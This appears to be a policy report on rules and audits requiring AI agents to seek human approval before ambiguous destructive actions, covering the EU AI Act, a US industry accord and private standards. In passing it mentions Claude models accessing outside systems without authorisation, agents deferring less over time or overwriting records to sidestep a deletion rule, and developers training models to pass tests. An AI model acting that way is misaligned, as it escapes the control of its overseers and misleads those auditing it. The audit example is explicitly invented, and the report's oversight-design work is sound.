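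A regulator could still try to read a duty to ask into Article 14. Nobody can follow an agent that handles hundreds of applications an hour, so its overseer may depend on it to raise the doubtful ones. Because Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's autonomy, the regulator could argue that people cannot "effectively" oversee such an agent unless it asks. That reading seems fair, but it doesn't set any of the figures an auditor needs, such as how many missed questions are too many. The duty would also cover only the risks Article 14 aims to reduce, which are risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It probably wouldn't apply to an agent that might wrongly delete a customer list, because the harm would be mostly financial.

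Under one paragraph of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The requirement applies whether the system's confidence in a match is 60 or 99.9 per cent, so an auditor needs only a record of who confirmed each match to check compliance.

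### Accuracy without calibration

The European Commission's *Article 15*, on accuracy and robustness, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider must declare that level, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use. The provider does not have to show that the system's confidence is calibrated, or that the system expresses any uncertainty at all.

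Two other parts of Article 15 come closer to requiring deference. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interacting with people, and providers may achieve this with "backup or fail-safe plans". An ambiguous instruction is arguably an inconsistency, and stopping to ask is arguably a fail-safe plan. However, such plans are optional, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions generally.

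The other part covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operations. That could apply to an agent that learns from a tired employee's approvals and then asks for approval less often.

Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics". A public benchmark for whether systems ask a human when uncertain could therefore appear without a change to the law, but providers would not have to use it.

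### Which systems their own providers assess

The European Commission's *Article 43* specifies who checks a high-risk system before sale. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the part on products. Together they provide three routes for checking a system.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
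| Other listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | The provider alone |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, with the AI Act's requirements added to the assessment |

Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

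The provider of a recruitment agent would therefore assess its own compliance. The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses without a new Act, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects in time.

Involving a notified body would not guarantee that anyone tests how the system behaves. Under *Annex VII* of the EU AI Act, the body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can run its own tests if the provider's do not satisfy it, which is more than the auditor of PIP's implants had to do. But it can only test against the Act's requirements, which do not require an uncertain system to ask a human.

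The amendment also introduces codes that specify which kinds of AI each notified body is competent to assess. The last code covers emerging technologies that the others do not, including "agentic AI". The EU now has a code for organisations qualified to assess agents, but no requirements written specifically for agents.

A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment. Changes that result from learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. A provider could state at the outset that its agent will learn each recruiter's habits. If the agent then deferred less and less, as the robots in Milli and colleagues' simulations did, the provider might not need a new assessment.

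### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

A system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. Developers replace the models behind their agents every few months, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

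According to Danish Standards, the quality management standard was the closest to publication in July 2026. Drafts on risk management and cybersecurity were out for public consultation, and drafts on bias and data quality were with the Commission. Providers cannot rely on any of these standards until the Commission has accepted it as harmonised. It is a little worrying that the first standard to be finished covers a company's procedures, since procedures were what PIP's auditor had checked.

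The draft standard most relevant to deference is prEN 18229-1, whose consultation ran until 20 August. Danish Standards lists it as "Logging", but its full title also mentions transparency and human oversight. Langer and colleagues name the wider framework it belongs to among the documents meant to guide tests of oversight.

The drafters will have to choose between the checklists and the empirical studies that Langer and colleagues compare. Anthropic's paid testers could all see and refuse the dangerous command, so that arrangement would have passed a checklist, yet most of them approved the command. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with an empirical study wherever the checklist gives no clear result. That would save money, but it would not have helped here, because the checklist result would have looked clear. For destructive actions, a study of the people who approve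 or refuse them seems necessary from the start.

They also don't settle how often to repeat a study, which might be after each update or change of staff. They warn against audits that rely on a company's own explanation after the event, because a company can defend almost any arrangement as the best possible one.

International standards are somewhat closer to the subject. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, covers how control passes between a system and a person, the cost of the transfer, and how to react to uncertainty during it. This is useful once a handover has started, but it does not settle when an agent should start one because an instruction is unclear. ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight, was still a committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025. Following either document does not by itself create a presumption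 of compliance with the AI Act. In the meantime, providers can consult national guidance, such as the guideline on Article 14 from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency.

### An American promise with dates

The US government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Later statements list xAI under its parent, SpaceX. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

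Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that under the Accord a company should have four layers: controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

The part closest to deference is a commitment to ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. It followed incidents at three of the signatories, including four cases in which Claude models entered outside systems without authorisation. This commitment concerns permission, and none of the four layers deals with what a model should do when a user's request has two meanings.

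In December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls and, if possible, convened independent directors to check that it is keeping to the Accord |

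Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. Oddly, a company can also hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply, and it writes those standards itself. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor alignment "around critical areas". A company could choose to include clarification requests among those areas, but the commitments don't require it to.

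The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms the same way. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The most detailed criticism of the audit commitment comes from an auditor, Desai (2026), who objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. It would still meet the commitment, as would a company that paid for a thorough investigation.

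The objection is sound, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may audit. European car makers also chose their own testing firms. The dated commitments don't specify what the auditor may see. AISI needed the model's complete written reasoning to reach its findings about Mythos 5, so an auditor with less access might miss the same behaviour and honestly report finding nothing.

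### A private standard for agents

Businesses that buy AI agents can already ask for a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard from mid-2025. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes it as the commercial initiative of a single small company. The standard covers six areas, from privacy to effects on society. The January 2026 version has 49 controls, some required and others optional, according to LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, certification combines an independent audit with more than 5,000 adversarial test scenarios, which the standard's owner updates every quarter.

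Some of the controls come close to requiring deference. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists tests for unauthorised tool calls under reliability, and formal approval processes under accountability. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Reliability Controls*, a software template for meeting two of the controls, flags output that fails to acknowledge uncertainty and blocks consequential actions that no human has approved.

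These checks cover doubt about facts and permission, but not doubt about what an instruction means. The first is listed with checks for invented citations and statistics, so it concerns facts, and the second concerns permission. An office agent that had misread "no longer need" could ask "Delete 412 records?", receive a yes and pass both. The template is one vendor's interpretation of the standard, which may demand less.

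Desai reports that AICPA, the American accountants' association, now offers AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, a common audit of a company's data controls, and that agents are retested every quarter. That schedule suits software far better than the surprise visits every five years in medical device law. It is harder to judge how strictly the tests separate good agents from bad ones. LatticeFlow AI links the controls in various standards to pass-or-fail evaluations, but its page for AIUC-1 had no such evaluations.

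Most of these descriptions come from companies that would gain customers from a widely adopted standard, whether or not it made agents safer. Aguardic, Mindgard, LatticeFlow AI and Credo AI all sell tools for testing or governing AI systems, and Credo AI announced in September 2026 that it had built AIUC-1 into its product.

### Holding a company to its own published rule

The clearest existing rules on when AI systems should ask humans are ones that AI companies wrote for their own models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should seek clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It also says that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid needless waiting, for example by asking a question and continuing with other work.

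OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. Under the 2025 editions, a model that is unsure what the user intends should make a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. If the user's goals are unclear in agentic work, it should err on the side of caution and try to minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding.

Unlike Article 14 and the Accord, both documents directly address preference uncertainty. Both also involve weighing the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, much as Chow's rule does, but without numbers.

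In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2011 and accepted an order about its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC could in principle treat promises about an agent's behaviour in the same way, including those made under the Accord, since a voluntary commitment can still be misleading. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman helps to lead the task force behind the Accord's deadlines. But an administration that wants companies to police themselves may not be keen to bring such a case.

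Proving deception would be difficult because the phrases "as appropriate" and "genuinely ambiguous" would let a company defend almost any single deletion. The company could also reply that its document describes how it wants the model to behave and doesn't claim that training has succeeded. An advertisement stating that an agent asks about 95 per cent of ambiguous deletion requests would be much easier to test. If independent trials found 60 per cent, the FTC could point to a false statement of fact. But companies don't have to publish such figures, and a few successful cases might persuade them to publish vaguer rules or none.

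The EU has a more direct tool in the 2026 amendment, which lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for AI, make a company's commitments legally binding during an investigation. A company that then breaks them faces periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the maximum is about €1.4 million a day. The AI Office must also publish its decisions.

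According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office has exclusive authority over AI systems when the same company or group develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on, with some exceptions. That would normally include an agent that OpenAI or Anthropic built on its own model. National authorities would usually oversee an agent that another company built on the same model.

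The AI Office could not enforce Anthropic's constitution directly, because it investigates breaches of the AI Act. It would first need to suspect such a breach, and for high-risk systems most of the relevant duties do not begin until December 2027. If it then accepted a commitment that an agent would "ask when appropriate", that commitment would be as vague as the constitution. A commitment never to delete personal records until a named person has approved the list would be far easier to enforce, since the AI Office could compare the deletions with the approvals.

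## What an auditable requirement could look like

A law could list every action for which an AI agent needs human approval. One entry might bar the agent from deleting personal records until a named person has approved the list of records to be deleted. Lawmakers could instead adopt a performance standard, which lets the agent decide when to ask and limits how often it may decide wrongly. Or they could require a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the agent defers well enough for its stated use and keeps that argument up to date after release.

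### Listing the actions that need approval

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, for irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data, and for unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's work. Users may add their own limits, for instance on large purchases. IMDA reasons that people can't oversee everything agents do at scale. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on regulation in the UK, also suggests that the government may want to require explicit approval for certain types of action. It notes that people who deploy an agent won't necessarily know what it will do.

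An auditor could check such a rule today by ordering a deletion, withholding approval and seeing whether the records survive. They could then compare the deletion log with the approvals. Neither step requires anyone to judge what the employee meant or how sure the agent was. In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues wanted to turn laws and good practice into rules of this kind, which a company either meets or doesn't, because broad principles had proved too expensive to implement and enforce.

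Training to the test matters least under this design because simple software outside the model can enforce the list. If the deletion tool cannot run without an approval, what the model learned in training makes no difference. IMDA prefers such controls to instructions in a prompt, especially for higher-risk actions. It also recommends blocking an action by default when nobody can be reached to approve it, or when the action is new and has no approval policy. This default would stop an agent from overwriting records to avoid a rule about deleting them, but it would also cause more interruptions.

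But a list doesn't measure uncertainty, because the office agent must stop whether a request is clear or ambiguous. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes sorting actions by reversibility and impact, then blocking some, allowing some and sending the rest to a person. This is meant to prevent both irreversible damage and people approving requests by reflex. Coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

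Developers also reduce the number of approval requests by making approvals last. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files expires with the session, but permission to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. CodeBuddy can prompt the user again if a later command looks suspicious. A legal list would need to specify how long an approval lasts, because otherwise a single approval could authorise a deletion months later.

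The list is probably the best of the three designs for an employee who hasn't decided which records to keep, since it protects the records until somebody chooses. It would help more if the law also required the approval screen to show details such as how many closed, duplicate and inactive accounts are on the list and whether anyone could restore them.

### Limiting how often the agent is wrong

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test then produces an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is within the acceptable rate. They want to separate the value judgement about how much failure society accepts from the measurement. They also argue that current practice leaves safety to users and human overseers who lack the means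 to assess the system, whereas a certificate makes the developer accountable. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) compares mandatory tests before release to crash tests for cars. It warns that without uniform measures, regulators would have only broad categories that may be too strict or too lax.

The method Levy and Perl recommend doesn't suit the office agent. It makes small random changes to inputs the system already handles correctly and estimates how often the answer would become wrong. This measures stability, not how often an agent misreads a request in the first place. The formal guarantee also requires the system's confidence scores to follow a normal distribution, and they often don't when the changes are typing errors in text given to a language model. Checking their example limit of one failure in a billion, borrowed from aviation, would take more than two billion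 billion samples under the inequality they cite. Counting errors on a few hundred requests is cruder but feasible.

Someone still has to choose the limit. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation, because courts and professional peers already know how to judge that. A regulator could give the test to experienced office assistants and use their error rates as a starting point.

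But there is reason to be stricter with the agent, because one model may make the same mistake in thousands of offices, while different assistants make different mistakes. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring agents, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) estimate that over 80 per cent of deployments depend on three model providers.

### A worked example for the record-deleting agent

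The protocol below is an illustration, and all its limits and results are invented.

1. **Trigger.** The agent must ask if nobody could restore the records afterwards and the request has at least two plausible readings that would delete different records. To count the readings, ten office workers see the request with the same context as the agent and mark what they would delete. A reading is plausible if at least two of them choose it.
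2. **Pairs.** The auditor writes 300 pairs of requests that the developer has never seen. One version is complete, such as "delete the accounts that closed before 2020", and the other has a gap, such as "delete the old accounts". The auditor also checks that the missing detail doesn't appear in the name or description of a tool, as Huang and colleagues did for *AM-Bench*, and runs trials to confirm that the gap changes the result.
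3. **Limits.** The auditor must be 95 per cent confident that the agent misses no more than 5 per cent of the deferrals it owes and asks needlessly about no more than 10 per cent of complete requests. With 300 requests of each kind, that allows 8 missed deferrals and 21 needless questions.
4. **Main test.** The auditor runs the product exactly as customers receive it, with its model, harness and system prompt, on a copy of a real database. A question counts only if it comes before the first deletion and sets out the possible readings. An approval prompt that the law requires anyway counts neither for nor against the agent.
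5. **Stakes.** The auditor repeats 100 of the incomplete requests with a tool that keeps deleted records for 30 days, and tells the agent so.
6. **People.** For a subsample, real employees answer the agent's questions and approve its lists, at the volume they would face at work. The auditor plants 30 wrong lists among them.
7. **After release.** The auditor samples logs every month, including sessions in which the agent deleted records without asking, and repeats the test with new pairs after each update.

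Two invented agents take the test. Neither fails both requests in any pair.

| | Limit | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about incomplete requests | | 294 of 300 | 293 of 300 |
| Missed deferrals | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Needless questions | 21 | 210 | 18 |
| Pairs with both requests handled correctly | | 84 of 300 | 275 of 300 |
| Asked when deletion was permanent | | 98 of 100 | 97 of 100 |
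| Asked when records were restorable | | 97 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Planted wrong lists that employees refused | | 11 of 30 | 22 of 30 |

A regulator who looked only at how often the agents asked about incomplete requests would pass both and rank Agent A slightly higher. But Agent A fails on needless questions, and it handled both requests in a pair correctly only 28 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent for Agent B. If one request in ten is ambiguous, Agent A will ask about 73 of every 100 requests and Agent B about 15. In this example, the employees who answer Agent A also catch fewer wrong lists, as one would expect when they get five times as many questions.

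Of the three designs, only the performance standard limits needless questions directly. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) shows why that limit matters for agents that set up engineering design problems from a written brief. Letting the main agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. When the researchers allowed questions only about details the agent had itself marked as assumptions, the needless questions stopped, but the agent lost three correct results because it didn't ask about some of those assumptions. The researchers suggest having the software track open assumptions instead of relying on the agent to ask. An office product could do this by blocking all deletions while an assumption about which records to delete is still open.

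In the stakes test, Agent A asks about as often when a mistake is reversible as when it isn't, which suggests that it asks without weighing the possible damage. The auditor should also apply a version of Moon's consistency check to the same 100 requests. It may be wise to publish these results without a pass mark at first. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested barely responded to the size of the possible damage, so a strict pass mark might fail nearly every product.

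In the main test, the agent should ask a question about an incomplete request because ten people read it in different ways. The test doesn't require a record of what the employee who wrote the request wanted, so it covers undecided employees better than a test based on written intentions. However, it can't show whether the agent's question helped them decide.

The performance standard is the design most vulnerable to developers training their models to pass the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies commit not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. It also suggests adding canary data, which can later reveal whether a model trained on it. These precautions help, but test requests usually pass through the developer's own servers, so the auditor should use each test set only once.

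### Arguing that the agent is safe enough

In a safety case for the office agent, the developer might claim that the agent asks before any irreversible deletion whose scope is unclear. The evidence could include the paired test, a description of the agent's training, and samples of customer logs. The developer would also have to explain why the test resembles real offices and what would invalidate the claim.

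*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a system for managing safety cases. Software would update each case after every round of design or testing, a government body or accredited third party would check it, and a registry would store the approved version. The aim is to let an outsider trace each risk to a safeguard and to the results that support that safeguard.

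Brundage and colleagues argue for ongoing assessment because AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when one of them changes. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, examine new releases as they happen, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to widen an investigation, because a company can formally satisfy a narrow one while leaving serious risks unexamined. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that regulators need to see what agents do in practice on an ongoing basis, because a company can meet its duties under the EU AI Act with periodic reports that give regulators too little information.

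This seems the best protection against training to the test for actions that no list covers. A developer whose agent gets a perfect score on the paired test would have to disclose whether training had rewarded the behaviour being tested, and customers' logs might show that the agent behaves differently in use. The safety case can also include evidence without a pass mark, such as interviews with users who were undecided when the agent asked them.

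The weakness is that nobody can say in advance what will pass review. One reviewer might accept 200 log samples, while another asks for 2,000. Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification. Of their four levels of assurance, the two highest are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the developer. For now, a reviewer would have to take some of the developer's evidence on trust.

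### Who takes the blame

A list of approvals shifts the most blame onto users because it puts an employee's name beside every deletion, even if the agent misread the request and the screen showed the employee only a number.

Reed and colleagues, whose work Microsoft helped to fund, explain why it is a mistake to regulate only the customer, meaning the organisation that uses an agent. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. The firms that adapt a model for a particular trade are often smaller and less technically skilled than the developer, and the customer may know nothing about the weaknesses that either has found. A rule aimed only at customers would therefore make them liable for risks they can't understand or control. Reed and colleagues would keep the customer primarily responsible but also hold developers and adapting firms accountable according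 to what they knew and could have prevented.

The performance standard fits that division best, because it measures the agent's mistakes separately from the employee's. The supplier is at fault if the office agent deletes records without asking and does so far more often than its certificate allows. If the customer has added a note telling the agent not to disturb anyone, the customer is at fault instead. An employee should be held responsible for an approval only if the screen showed the choices and their consequences.

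Customers would need access to the test results to argue any of this. UK financial rules are a precedent. They require firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses problems, cooperates with the regulator and lets auditors in. According to Reed and colleagues, this encouraged suppliers to offer contract terms written for financial services, which indirectly brought them under regulation.

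### Who pays

A list would be the cheapest requirement for small firms to meet, because a gate in the deletion tool is ordinary software and the logs already exist. The paired test costs more, mainly because of the human reading rather than the 700 automated runs. Ten people reading 600 requests each would take 100 hours at a minute per request, and the auditor needs new pairs after every update. A small company that builds an office agent on another company's model would bear this cost itself, since a certificate for the model alone is weak evidence about the product.

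A public body could reduce the cost by maintaining a large, secret bank of pairs for all auditors to use. A supplier could also certify one standard configuration for small customers to install unchanged. Trout and colleagues, several of whom work for insurers, suggest using performance test scores to set premiums. A firm with a mediocre agent might then pay more for insurance instead of losing access to the market, though this would do little to help a customer whose records the agent had deleted.

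A safety case is the most expensive of the three because specialists must write it and others must check it. Brundage and colleagues concede that mandatory audits could burden innovators without a proportionate gain in safety. Their proposal concerns developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. They suggest government purchasing rules as an option between a general mandate and no action. An office agent from a five-person company would rarely justify a full safety case, but the model it runs on might.

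### Relaxing the list as evidence builds

Regulators could also combine the designs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends setting approval points according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, then relaxing them for agents that prove reliable. The paired test could provide evidence of that reliability. Every office agent would at first need approval for permanent deletions, and one that performed like Agent B could later skip approval for requests with only one plausible reading.

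The agent would then decide which requests are ambiguous, and no approval prompt would catch the ones it missed. If one request in ten is ambiguous and the agent misses at most 5 per cent of those, it would delete records on a guess in at most one request in 200. A regulator might accept that rate for old marketing contacts but not for medical records. Any exemption should lapse when the developer changes the model, and approval should be compulsory again until the new version has passed.
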